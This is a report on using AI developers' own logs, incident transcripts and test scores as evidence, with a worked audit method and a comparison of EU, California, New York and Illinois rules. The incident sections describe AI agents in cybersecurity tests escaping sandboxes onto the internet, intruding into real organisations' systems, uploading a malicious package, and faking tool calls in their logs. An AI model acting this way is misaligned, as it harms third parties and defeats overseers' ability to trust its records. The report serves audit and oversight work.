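# AI developers' own records as evidence: admissibility, verification, custody and access

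## What AI developers record and who needs it as evidence

AI developers, the companies and research groups that train AI models, keep extensive records of the machines they use, their systems' runs and their test scores. Outsiders have few other sources, so a regulator that wants to know how much computing power went into a model, or a business that suspects an AI system of breaking into its servers, usually has to ask the developer for its files. These files are self-produced records, meaning logs, reports or test results made by the party whose conduct they describe.

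Other industries faced this problem long ago and addressed it partly through independent auditors. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that AI systems get less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or food supply chains, and that third parties are right to distrust companies "checking their own homework". Yet outsiders can rarely do without a company's own records. The practical task is to work out what a given record can prove and to whom.

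### Compute records

Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run a model. Engineers usually count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. The most basic record of compute comes from the scheduler, the program that assigns jobs to machines in a data centre. It logs which processors each job used and for how long, so that staff can share out the cluster and track costs. Adding up these entries gives the total accelerator-hours, also called GPU-hours after the graphics processors that do most of the calculation.

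To turn hours into FLOP, a developer needs the peak speed of the chip, which the manufacturer publishes, and the share of that peak which the run achieved, which the developer measures. Ciarfaglia, Cipolla and colleagues (2026), in *EngGPT2*, set out the sum for an Italian model. The main phase of training took about 235,000 hours on chips with a peak of 312 trillion operations per second, at 21% of peak, or 65.52 trillion:

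235,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 65.52 × 10¹² FLOP per second ≈ 5.5 × 10²² FLOP

Later phases bring the total to 5.7 × 10²² FLOP. The team uses this figure to place the model well below 10²⁵ FLOP, the threshold above which the EU's AI Act adds further duties. The developer therefore has an interest in reporting a low total, which spares it work and supports the team's pitch that the model is cheap to build. That interest hardly matters here, because the project's roughly 250,000 GPU-hours would come to less than 3 × 10²³ FLOP even if every chip had run at full speed throughout. A sceptic can ignore the 21% and check only the hours.

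For models closer to the EU threshold, much depends on what the developer chose to count, since even honest totals can measure different things. *Apertus* (2025) puts the training of its largest model at 6.74 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about two thirds of the threshold. It also reports some 6 million GPU-hours for the main run, but calls this an underestimate because it excludes loading the model and the overhead from failures and downtime. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) reports hours only for the versions that led to the released model, and says it excludes tests, discarded runs and retries. *It's All Training* (2026), whose team collected every scheduler job connected with its project, shows how much such exclusions can leave out. Of 16,044 GPU-hours, the final set of training data took 6,144.6, and the rest went on exploratory development. Even the larger figure omits the team's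 calls to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which ran on someone else's machines.

### Incident records

An incident record describes something that went wrong. The rawest form is the transcript, which software writes as an AI agent works. An agent is a model that acts through tools, such as by running commands on a computer. The transcript stores the agent's inputs, written reasoning, actions and their results. Monitoring programs may add alerts, employees write internal reports, and the company may then send notices to the people affected and the authorities.

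Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how the company, which makes the Claude models, went from raw transcripts to a public statement. Anthropic began searching its transcripts on 23 July 2026, two days after its rival OpenAI disclosed that OpenAI models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. Staff reviewed 141,006 runs of tests in which a model must break into a mock network and find a hidden piece of text. In six runs, which made up three incidents, Claude had reached the open internet and entered the systems of a real organisation. Anthropic notified the three organisations and its testing partner, Irregular, on 27 July, and published its account three days later. The two organisations that Anthropic had managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions, so their first sign of them came from transcripts Anthropic kept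 to measure a model's hacking skill.

The transcripts are machine output, but the account based on them was written by a company with products to sell, which had to decide what caused the break-ins. The company blames a misconfigured connection and judges the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", where the harness is the software that surrounds the model. A reader could dispute that judgment, because the same post describes how one model uploaded a malicious software package to a public registry after its written reasoning had included the point that doing so on the real internet would be an actual attack. The model went ahead because its reasoning ended in the mistaken conclusion that everything around it was simulated.

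### Test results

A test first produces raw outputs, which are the model's answers to a set of tasks. A program scores them, and the developer picks some of the scores to include in a technical report or a system card, the document that describes a model's tests and risks at release. For example, Anthropic's system card for the Mythos 5 model included two benchmarks (standard sets of tasks) on finding unknown weaknesses in software. The developer controls every stage of this process, and each stage loses some information.

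Engineers run many tests to check that training is on course, and compare the model with competitors later. Ciarfaglia and colleagues tested EngGPT2 and its rivals with the same settings for how randomly a model picks its words, then retested models with their makers' recommended settings where these existed. A model can therefore have two correct scores, and a reader who sees only one cannot tell which settings produced it. The team also devised two measures, which divide the average score by the amount of training data and by the size of the part of the model active at any moment. Both favour small models trained on little data, such as EngGPT2.

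Developers can also have an interest in low test scores. A high score on general ability helps sell a model, but a high score on dangerous ability costs the developer money. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes how recent models crossed thresholds for help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, which triggered stronger protections under the developers' own safety rules. Anyone who reads a score therefore needs to know whether the developer wanted it to be high or low.

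### Who relies on the records

A court decides whether the developer is liable for a harm. In an ordinary civil case the claimant must show that her version is more likely true than not, while a criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. A regulator decides whether the developer complied with a rule. The proof it needs varies with the statute and the penalty, and its decision may have to survive a challenge in court. According to *Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026), American judges review an agency's action on the grounds the agency gave when it acted, and do not accept new reasons afterwards. An agency therefore needs the logs that support its decision before it acts.

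The effect of a record, or of its absence, also depends on who has the burden of proof. Cen and Alur, in *Access and Evidence in AI Auditing*, compare the legal presumption to the starting hypothesis of a statistical test, which the tester rejects only when the evidence against it is strong enough. A missing training log helps the developer if the law presumes that it complied, but hurts it if it must prove compliance.

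Auditors and evaluators give an opinion on a claim and state how confident they are. Accountants distinguish limited assurance from the stronger reasonable assurance. For AI, Brundage and colleagues propose four levels:

| Level | What the auditor relies on | What can still escape |
|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks of tests, plus company statements taken largely at face value | Any intentional concealment |
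| 2, moderate | Months of work, samples of logs, repeats of some company tests | Undisclosed training runs, sophisticated fraud |
| 3, high | Years of continuous monitoring and full access to models | Tampering with the monitoring itself, collusion |
| 4, very high | Checks built to catch active deception, down to the hardware | Wholly new methods of evasion |

Even a careful evaluator relies on the developer's records. When METR (2026), an independent evaluation organisation, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its Claude Opus 4.6 model, it used its own measurements and outside research. It also used a version of the report with five passages withheld from the public, a draft of an internal Anthropic review, and the company's answers to its questions.

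A state checking whether another state is complying with an agreement has the hardest job, because the other side may have a government's resources and a motive to cheat, and there may be no court that both accept. Brundage and colleagues designed their fourth level for such cases, and mention cooperation between the United States and China. In January 2026 they considered this level infeasible, but guessed that it might become feasible in late 2027 if serious investment began soon. The public applies no agreed standard, and customers, journalists and voters mostly see what the developer chooses to publish.

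### Five questions about any record

Anthropic said in its July post that Claude models had broken into real systems in three incidents during cybersecurity tests. The evidence was the set of transcripts that staff had searched. Anyone who wants to rely on that set has to check separately whether it is authentic, unaltered, complete, accurate and relevant.

In law, authenticating a transcript means showing that it is what the party offering it says it is. Here, that means showing that it is the stored run of a particular Claude model on a particular test, and not a run of another model or a later reconstruction.

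A record has integrity if nobody has changed it since it was written. The usual check is a hash, a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file. Changing even one character changes the hash. Comparing hashes proves little when the file's owner also holds the only copy of the earlier hash, because the owner can edit the file and compute a new one. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) therefore proposes checking a log against material that another party holds. A mismatch can also have a legitimate cause. Anthropic promised to release one transcript with light redactions, and the redacted copy will have a different hash from the original.

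The July evidence failed on completeness. A record is complete if it covers every event it should. In September, Anthropic reported that its search, which had relied on AI agents, had missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Staff came across them in August while gathering material for METR. They contained a fourth incident, from January 2026, three months before the earliest of the other three. The company then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. Even if all 141,006 original transcripts were genuine, unaltered, accurate and relevant, the count of three incidents was still wrong. No hash could have exposed the error, because a hash covers only the files that somebody thought to include.

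The missing transcripts at least existed, but Zhao points to a worse case, in which nobody ever recorded the event. No entry in a log can reveal that omission. The remedy is an independent record, written by a person or system that neither the developer nor its AI agent controls. For instance, if an agent sends emails, the mail gateway logs each delivery whether or not the agent does.

Accuracy concerns whether the content is true. In all three July incidents, the test's opening instructions included the false statement that Claude had no internet access, and the transcripts preserve it. An auditor who took that statement as proof that the test was sealed off would have been wrong, even though the transcript was authentic, unaltered, complete and relevant. Brandes found the same limit in automated checks on specimen records of decisions, because a false record passes every check. Brandes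 also cites a survey of 100 practitioners by Chappidi and colleagues, in which some respondents described coworkers who adjusted the timing and content of records, or falsified them.

A record must be relevant to the claim it is used to support. The models in these tests ran without the filters and monitoring that Anthropic puts on its public products. Even perfect transcripts would show what the models did without those safeguards, but would not settle whether the Claude that paying customers use could do the same. Anthropic says its safeguards would have blocked the behaviour, and that claim needs separate evidence.

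### Admissibility, weight and custody

Of these users, only courts have formal rules of admissibility, which determine whether a court may consider an item of evidence. Weight is how far the decision-maker then believes the item and relies on it. A judge may admit a developer's scheduler log but give it little weight because the developer had a reason to keep the total low. Auditors, regulators and other states can generally consider whatever they can obtain, so their decision is nearly always about weight. Admissibility and weight can overlap. *Artificial Intelligence as Evidence* (Grimm, Grossman and Cormack, 2021) says that judges deciding whether to admit an AI system's output should ask whether the system is valid (measures what it is supposed to measure) and reliable (gives consistent results in similar circumstances). A court might therefore exclude a doubtful test score instead of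 admitting it and giving it little weight.

Custody covers who holds a record, who can change or copy it, and the documented history of both. It also affects the record's weight as evidence. Anthropic held the transcripts, ran the search and announced the count. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*, the company has since engaged METR for an initial eight weeks, with access to employees and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. This lets a second organization examine the records, but access alone does not transfer custody of them.

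Some parts of a developer's account can also deserve more weight than others. Anthropic had little to gain by inventing a fourth break-in, so a regulator can fairly readily believe that it happened. But the company's view that faulty set-up was more to blame than its models serves its own interests, so a regulator would want to check it against the transcripts or METR's findings before relying on it.

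## Stating the claim and naming the records that could settle it

A regulator who doubted Anthropic's count of three incidents would first have to establish which tests the count covered, over which months, and what made a run an incident. Otherwise nobody can tell which transcripts are relevant, and the company can answer an unfavorable finding by saying that it meant something else. Zhao sets out a method for specifying these details in advance.

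### Four things to fix before reading any record

Zhao calls a claim about an AI agent auditable when the parties have specified four things:

1. the policy that the claim refers to, and its version;
2. the actions and the period it covers;
3. the records needed to settle it, which the auditor must be able to obtain, and who writes each one;
4. the decision rule, which links the evidence to a verdict.

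The timing of the claim matters because a developer that has already read its logs can define "incident" to exclude embarrassing events. Trust in a record depends on who wrote it and who could have changed it since.

A claim that every action complied with a policy can receive one of three verdicts. The claim is contradicted if the records establish that even one genuine action within its scope broke the policy. It is supported if every recorded action in scope complied and there is evidence that the records include all such actions. Otherwise it is undecidable, and the auditor names the missing record. An auditable claim can still be undecidable, for instance because someone lost a log.

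### A worked case

Zhao illustrates the method with invented records. A firm's AI agent summarises the documents in one folder and emails them out. The firm states that "a person approves every external email", without specifying a policy, period or record.

The auditable version of the claim is that every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm in March 2026 complied with version 3 of policy P-7. Under P-7, each such email needs a grant, a permission issued by the firm's authorization server. The grant must name the recipient and the attachment's hash, and a signed-in person must approve it before the email goes out. One grant may cover several documents for the same recipient.

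Three logs bear on the claim. The agent writes its own log, the authorization server records grants, and the mail gateway records deliveries. Every external email must pass through the gateway.

Suppose the auditor starts with only the agent's settings, which include an approval step and also let the agent write to any address. The settings show what the agent could do but don't record what it sent in March, so the auditor can't settle the claim from them alone.

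The logs show that on 4 March the agent sent an email labelled tx-19. The server recorded a user's approval at 10:02:11, and the gateway delivered the email four seconds later. The recipient and the attachment's hash match in all three logs, so tx-19 met the policy. The claim about March still depends on whether every other email met it too.

Two days later the agent sent an email, tx-23, to a press address. The agent's log contains a confirmation from the chat window under the user's account, but no grant. The gateway's records show that the email was delivered. The server's log is complete for the relevant period and contains no matching grant, so this one email contradicts the claim about March.

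For tx-31, the agent's log again lists no grant, but the firm lost the server's log for that hour while moving its storage. A grant may have existed, so the auditor cannot call this email a violation. The auditor marks tx-31 as undecidable and reports the lost log as a record-keeping failure.

The agent's log contains three emails with attachments, while the gateway shows four from the agent's account, even though the log's signatures are valid. The agent may have sent the fourth email by an unlogged route, its log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the account. The claim can't be settled for this email until another record shows who sent it.

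The contradiction applies to the rewritten claim. The firm could argue that its public statement is still true, because the chat window logged a confirmation and so, on an ordinary reading, somebody may well have approved tx-23. The rewritten claim also leaves out emails without attachments. Whoever words the auditable version of a claim therefore has a good deal of influence over the result.

### Why support needs more evidence than contradiction

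In one possible version of March, the agent sends two emails, each with a valid grant. In another, it also sends a third email without a grant and leaves it out of its log. The agent's log is identical in both versions, so anyone who reads only that log must reach the same verdict. That verdict can't be "supported", which would be wrong in the second version, or "contradicted", which would be wrong in the first, so it must be "undecidable". Zhao builds the paper's proofs on this argument.

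Contradicting the claim takes much less evidence than confirming it. One email that was actually sent and a complete log of grants with none covering that email are enough, no matter how many other records are missing. The log has to be complete because the violation is the absence of a grant.

Zhao uses this to derive three conditions for supporting a claim about an agent. The first, coverage, requires evidence that rules out an unrecorded violation. That evidence usually comes from an independent record that no relevant action can bypass, such as the gateway's log.

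The second is authorization tied to the action. Records outside the agent's control must show that a person approved the specific recipient and attachment. A click in the agent's own window is not enough, because the agent's software recorded it. Zhao does not ask for separate approval of each email, since people who must confirm everything may come to trust the system too readily. Approval for a defined batch of emails can still be checked.

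The third condition is a test of completeness, separate from the test of integrity. In a hash chain, each log entry includes a hash of the previous one, which exposes later edits but not omissions. Zhao cites *Hearsay*, a preprint in which Dai and colleagues injected 28 omissions and fabrications. A hash chain over the log kept by the agent's own software flagged none of them, while a log kept outside that software flagged all 28.

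The proofs assume a simplified world in which the audited party (the agent and the team that runs it) may omit actions from its records but never invents them. They also assume that independent writers are accurate, that the audited party cannot alter or forge their records, and that an approval from a signed-in account always comes from the account's owner.

Some of this is doubtful for an AI developer. In the email case, other teams at the same firm run the gateway and the authorization server. That may satisfy a manager who is checking on an agent, but a regulator who distrusts the whole company needs records written by someone outside it, such as the recipient's mail provider. Agents also sometimes invent records. *Agentic process evidence* (Kainan and Hershman, 2026) cites an independent review of the July break-in at Hugging Face, which found faked tool calls in roughly 7% of the transcripts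 it evaluated. The three conditions still hold if agents can fabricate entries, because a log that can contain inventions proves even less than one that can only have gaps. But the possibility of fabrication weakens a contradiction that relies partly on the agent's own entries, as the one about tx-23 does.

Meeting all three conditions may still not be enough. For example, if the agent can send email without going through the gateway, the gateway's log does not cover every action.

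### What the method takes from auditors

Accountants have long worked this way. *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), an international standard from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), covers checks on matters other than past financial results, such as a company's compliance with a law. Before accepting such work, the accountant must establish that the criteria for judging the matter are suitable and that she can expect to obtain the evidence. Suitable criteria let different practitioners reach reasonably consistent results, and vague descriptions of expectations do not qualify. The standard gives the example of customer satisfaction, which one company might measure by complaints resolved and another by repeat purchases. Compute totals similarly depend on whether failed runs are counted.

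ISAE 3000 also offers some protection against a client who keeps narrowing the question. An accountant can report on only part of a subject, but may then have to make clear that the report does not cover the whole. She cannot change the terms of the job without reasonable justification, and if they change, she cannot disregard evidence she already has. A firm that had seen its March logs could not simply exclude emails without attachments from the audit. Amendments from IAASB (2026) cover the use of outside experts and apply to engagements beginning on or after 15 December 2026. An accountant auditing an AI developer would probably need such experts.

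IAASB's *ISA 315 (Revised 2019)*, a standard for financial audits, makes a distinction similar to the one between integrity and completeness. It separates occurrence (the events in the books really happened) from completeness (the books contain every event that belongs in them). The accountancy body ACCA teaches its students that the two are tested in opposite directions. An auditor tests occurrence by picking entries in the sales ledger and looking for the orders behind them, and tests completeness by starting from the orders and looking for the entries. For the email agent, the completeness test starts from the gateway's log and looks for matching entries in the agent's log, which turns up the fourth email.

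Some events leave only electronic traces. ISA 315 gives the example of a telephone company, whose auditor cannot observe past calls and so tests the controls that ensure the billing system records them correctly. An auditor who uses a scheduler log to check training compute is in much the same position.

Auditors treat small errors differently from Zhao. They ask whether an error is material, meaning large enough to matter to the report's users, and can give a qualified conclusion that accepts an account "except for" a specific problem. Zhao leaves out materiality and sampling, so one unapproved email in 100,000 contradicts the March claim as fully as 50,000 would. A developer that expects occasional failures would do better to claim a rate, such as approval for at least 99.9% of emails, because a single exception would not disprove it.

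### Three developer claims, rewritten

Zhao's examples concern deployed agents, not training compute or incident reports, but the same four elements fit those topics too. In these illustrative rewrites, the letters and dates are placeholders for details the developer would have to supply.

| Claim | Records | Writers | Decision rule | Out of reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **"This training run stayed under the threshold."** Training model M, from its first job on 1 January to release on 30 June, took less than 10²⁵ FLOP under counting rule R, version 2, which includes failed and discarded runs. | Job logs; list of all clusters used; bills or power readings | Developer's scheduler; cloud provider or data-centre operator | Contradicted if genuine jobs already add up to 10²⁵ or more. Supported if outside records account for all chip-hours and the total stays below 10²⁵ at the highest speed the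 evidence allows. Otherwise undecidable. | Work on machines that no record covers; whether the model is dangerous |
| **"We reported every serious incident."** Every event from January to June that met definition D, version 1, reached the regulator within the deadline in policy P, version 1. | Transcripts and alerts; staff reports; complaints; the regulator's log of reports received | Developer's software and staff; affected parties; regulator | Contradicted if one genuine incident has no timely entry in a complete regulator's log. Supported if independent records would reveal every incident and each has a timely report. Otherwise undecidable. | Incidents that left no trace; borderline cases if D calls for judgment |
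| **"The model scored 80% on this test."** Model snapshot S answered 400 of the 500 tasks in version 1.2 of test T correctly on 3 May, with settings C and scoring program V. | All 500 answers; settings; hash of the snapshot; answer key; results of a rerun | Developer's test software; test publisher; outside evaluator | Supported if the full set of answers comes from S, rescoring gives 400 and a rerun falls within a margin fixed beforehand. Contradicted if rescoring gives another number. Otherwise undecidable. | Results on other tasks; better or worse runs that nobody disclosed |

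The compute claim concerns a total, so a single job is unlikely to contradict it. An incomplete set of jobs still can, because further jobs can only raise the total. Supporting the claim requires an account of all the machines.

For incidents, the regulator's log serves the same purpose as the grant log in the email case. It can quickly reveal an unreported incident, but it is almost impossible to fully support a claim that every incident was reported, because victims may notice nothing, as happened in July. A developer could instead claim only that it reported every incident found by a specified search of specified transcripts. That claim is much easier to support but much less useful. Anthropic could truthfully have made it in July, even though its search had missed a fourth incident.

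A score can pass every check and still mislead. Zhao reran a test of methods for spotting AI agents with more permissions than their tasks need, and reproduced the full output exactly. One method scored 0.654 on a scale from 0 to 1, but flagging every agent scores 0.601. The method's results also ranged from 0.411 to 0.961 across the test's six data sources. On one source, a rule that looked only at the order of the declarations scored 1.000, so scores there reflect how the data was assembled. The rerun supports the claim about the score, but a buyer would be wrong to infer that the method will catch excessive permissions in a new system.

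### Claims that records cannot settle

It helps to include in the evidence a list of the claims it supports and those it does not, as Brandes does in records of changes to public registries.

Logs usually cannot show intent. In the email case, neither a grant nor a click shows what the user understood when approving a document. Causation is also hard to establish from logs. Anthropic's transcripts cannot settle whether the set-up or the model was more at fault for the July break-ins, because that depends on what a better model would have done with the same internet connection. Further experiments might help answer that question.

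Some policies are also hard to check mechanically, so someone has to read the material and judge whether they were followed. Zhao gives the example of a rule that an agent must not disclose identifying information, and Kainan and Hershman give the example of whether a code change does what a written request asked for.

A firm may gain from poor record-keeping, because losing the right log can turn a contradicted claim into an "undecidable" one. Reporting the loss separately makes it visible, but Zhao leaves open who should bear the uncertainty when the records cannot settle a claim. The method as a whole is untested. Zhao suggests testing it by planting known violations, deleting some of the records and counting how often auditors reach the right verdict.

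An auditor cannot check the claim "the model is safe", because it names no policy, period or records. A developer who wants to defend it can write a safety case, which is an argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe. The developer might start from the model's low scores on questions about biological weapons, infer that the model could give an attacker little help, and conclude that it can release the model. An auditor can check the scores, but the two inferences are open to dispute even if every record is perfect, because the questions may have been too easy or an attacker may have better ways of drawing answers out of the model. A safety case can address what the public cares about most, whether the model is safe, but the developer chooses the argument and much of the evidence. A regulator can have the factual premises audited, and then has to judge for itself whether the conclusion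 follows.

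## What the law makes developers record, report and keep

Auditors can assess only the records that exist. Until recently, developers alone decided what to record, but legislators now require some records. The European Union's rules cover logs and technical files. Laws in California, New York and Illinois focus on reports and published documents, and contain little about the logs behind them.

### Logs and technical files in the European Union

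The EU's AI Act sets separate duties for high-risk systems, which serve sensitive purposes such as sorting job applications, and for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots.

Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be able to log events automatically throughout its life. The log has to help people spot risks, monitor the system after sale and follow how customers operate it. The article lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd: the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who checked the result. Makers of other systems have to work out which events to log.

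Articles 18 and 19 require the provider (the company that puts the system on the market) to keep the technical documentation for ten years, but let it delete logs after as little as six months. The provider has to keep only the logs it controls. A job applicant who sues after a year might obtain a full description of how the system was meant to work but no record of how it scored her. The EU has postponed these duties until December 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2028 for systems built into regulated products.

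The provider may also lack information it needs. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, worked with a bank on a compliance guide for a system that uses another company's model to help read CVs, score applicants and draw up a shortlist. The firm that builds the system must meet the high-risk rules, but the model's developer holds some of the technical information. If that developer changes the model, the firm's log might show that scores shifted but not why.

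General-purpose models have had their own rules since August 2025. Article 53 requires the developer to write technical documentation and give it on request to the AI Office, the EU body that supervises these models. Annex XI lists the contents, which include the compute used, the training time and how the developer trained and tested the model. For the most capable models, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk, the developer must also describe its evaluation methods and results in detail. The Annex requires a compute total, but not the scheduler logs that an outsider could use to check it.

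Article 53 sets no retention period. Under Article 54, a developer based outside the EU must appoint a representative there, who keeps a copy of the documentation for ten years after the model reaches the market. Developers who sign the EU's voluntary Code of Practice to show compliance also commit to keeping model documentation for ten years.

Article 55 requires developers of systemic-risk models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The Code sets deadlines for the first report: two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. A final report is due within 60 days of the incident's resolution. It must include a root-cause analysis that covers the model's outputs and the inputs behind them, and the developer must keep the file for at least five years. Nobody could write that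 analysis properly without the transcripts, so of all these rules, this one comes closest to requiring developers to keep them.

### Reports to American states

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). The Act's text, reproduced in the archive AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million, which the Act calls large frontier developers, must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, summarise their risk assessments when they release a model, and normally send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of risks from internal use every three months.

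All frontier developers must report a critical safety incident to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell a suitable authority. The Act recognises four kinds of incident:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and this leads to death or injury;
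- a catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, which causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The report gives the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description and whether internal use was involved. The developer need not attach any logs.

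SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made reasonably and in good faith. The ban covers every frontier developer, but the Act's penalties apply only to large ones. The Act's only retention duty requires developers that redact a published document to keep the redacted passages for five years. It does not require them to keep the test results on which the document is based.

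Earlier drafts required independent audits starting in 2030, but lawmakers dropped them, according to an analysis from the California Legislature. They also narrowed the definitions of some incidents to cover only those that cause actual harm, and lowered the maximum penalty, which had been $10 million, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis.

New York's RAISE Act would originally have made developers keep enough detail about their tests and results for third parties to replicate the testing, according to the National Law Review. Developers would have had to keep these records for as long as the model was in use, plus five years. A later article in the same publication confirms that the duty was still in the Act when Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025.

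Amendments signed on 27 March 2026 removed New York's duty to keep replicable test details. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) repeals the original article and substitutes a new one, whose sections on transparency and reporting contain no such duty. As in California, the developer publishes summaries and keeps redacted passages for five years. The Act therefore does not ensure that the settings and answers behind a published score will still exist if an evaluator doubts it. The new version takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the state's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act (2026) page. It gives the Department of Financial Services broad power to make rules, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains. The department can consider further reporting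 or publication requirements, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), so some of the lost detail may be required again.

Illinois requires the audits that California had dropped. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) reports that Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026 and that it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee cannot depend on the findings. The auditor can see all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted documents, and must report whether the developer has "substantially complied", any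 deviations, and the information used in the audit.

The audit covers Section 10 of the Act, on frameworks, transparency reports and truthful statements, but the duty to report incidents is in Section 15. The Act does not expressly require the auditor to check that the developer reported every incident. The auditor can still examine incidents indirectly, because the developer must follow its own framework, and the framework must describe how the developer identifies and responds to incidents.

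In Illinois, the developer chooses an auditor with "demonstrated competence", and the state has no register of auditors. The 2025 draft of California's AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency, which would also have taken reports of misconduct. California's SB 813, as drafted that year, would have let the attorney general designate private bodies to certify developers' safety measures.

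### The duties compared

| Law | Who is covered | What they must record or report | How long they keep it | Who receives it | Deadline | Maximum penalty for falsehood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **EU AI Act, high-risk systems** (from December 2027 or August 2028) | Providers | Event logs; technical documentation; serious incidents | Logs at least 6 months; documentation 10 years | National authorities | Incidents usually within 15 days | €7.5 million or 1% of worldwide turnover for false information to authorities |
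| **EU AI Act, general-purpose models** (since August 2025) | Model developers; incident duty only for systemic-risk models | Technical documentation; serious incidents | Under the Code, 10 years for documentation and 5 for incident files | AI Office | Under the Code, 2 to 15 days for a first incident report | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
| **California SB 53** (since January 2026) | Frontier developers, with extra duties for large ones | Frameworks; transparency reports; critical safety incidents | Redacted passages 5 years | Public; Office of Emergency Services | Incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if life is at risk | $1 million per violation, large developers only |
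| **New York RAISE Act** (from January 2027) | Same thresholds as California | Much the same as California | Redacted passages 5 years | Public; an office in the Department of Financial Services | Incidents within 72 hours, or 24 if life is at risk | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| **Illinois SB 315** (from January 2027; audits from 2028) | Same thresholds as California | Much the same, plus an annual audit report | Audit report while a model is in use plus 5 years; redacted passages 5 years | Public; emergency management agency; attorney general | Incidents within 72 hours, or 24 if life is at risk; audit report published within 30 days | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations, large developers only |

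The EU fines are whichever amount is higher. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* covers the New York penalties. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, just enough to count as large, a $1 million penalty is 0.2% of a year's sales. One California penalty would cost such a company less than losing a major customer, though an official finding that it had lied could also drive that customer away.

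### A break-in under the laws of July 2026

The July break-in at Hugging Face happened during OpenAI's internal cybersecurity tests. Kainan and Hershman write that the models bypassed controls meant to keep them off the internet, and that about 1,200 agents exchanged messages they were not supposed to share. Of the laws in the table, only SB 53 and the EU's rules for general-purpose models applied at the time.

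Whether SB 53 required OpenAI to report this episode depends on whether it was a critical safety incident. Two of the four categories of incident require death or injury, and none is known here. A third, harm from a catastrophic risk, fits poorly because the Act defines such a risk by outcomes on the scale of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The fourth is deception of the developer. The agents evaded controls and faked some tool calls, and because the test was designed to measure hacking, OpenAI could not easily argue that it was designed to provoke deception. But a lawyer could dispute whether the agents deceived OpenAI in order to evade its controls, and whether the episode showed a materially higher catastrophic risk.

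If the incident qualified, SB 53 required OpenAI to send the Office of Emergency Services the date, its reasons for reporting, a short description and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. The report was due within 15 days of discovery, and OpenAI disclosed the break-in on 21 July, so the deadline was 5 August at the latest. If the incident did not qualify, SB 53 required no incident report, but OpenAI still had to follow its own framework, send its regular summary of internal risks and avoid misleading statements about them. In either case, SB 53 did not require OpenAI to keep any agent transcripts.

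The EU's rules might have produced a much fuller record. OpenAI has signed the Code of Practice, which would call for a first report within five days of learning of a serious cybersecurity breach, followed by the root-cause analysis and a file kept for five years. However, the Act counts an incident as serious only if it leads to certain kinds of harm, such as serious damage to property or a breach of fundamental rights. The Act's duties also apply to models on the EU market, so tests of an unreleased model may fall outside them. The Commission could not fine developers of general-purpose models until 2 August 2026.

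The New York and Illinois laws copy California's four kinds of incident almost word for word. Had they been in force, OpenAI would have faced the same question with less time to answer it.

### What the duties leave open

None of these laws links a record to the claim it is supposed to prove or disprove. A regulator with a full set of California's incident reports could tell whether a report arrived on time, but not whether any incident is missing. Lateness can also be hard to prove in New York and Illinois, where the 72 hours can start once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. The regulator would need the alerts and staff messages that show who knew what, and when, but the incident-reporting rules do not require the developer to keep them.

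A duty to keep every log would not solve this alone. Kainan and Hershman, who work for the software company JFrog, observe that a transcript with no record of the outcome it affected "is only a pile of logs". They propose a signed statement that ties each piece of finished work to the sessions behind it. Their format for session logs requires the name and version of the software around the model but makes the model's identity optional. That might suit a company tracing faulty code, but a regulator investigating a particular model would need that field to be compulsory.

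The laws also do little to ensure that anyone independent of the developer holds a copy of its records. State agencies receive summaries and reports. The EU representative who keeps the technical documentation works for the developer. In Illinois, the developer may require the auditor to read materials on the developer's premises and may restrict copying and note-taking. The developer must publish a redacted audit report and send that version to the state, but DLA Piper (2026) notes that no state body has an explicit right to the unredacted report. If the developer later loses the underlying logs, the auditor may have nothing to compare with the developer's account.

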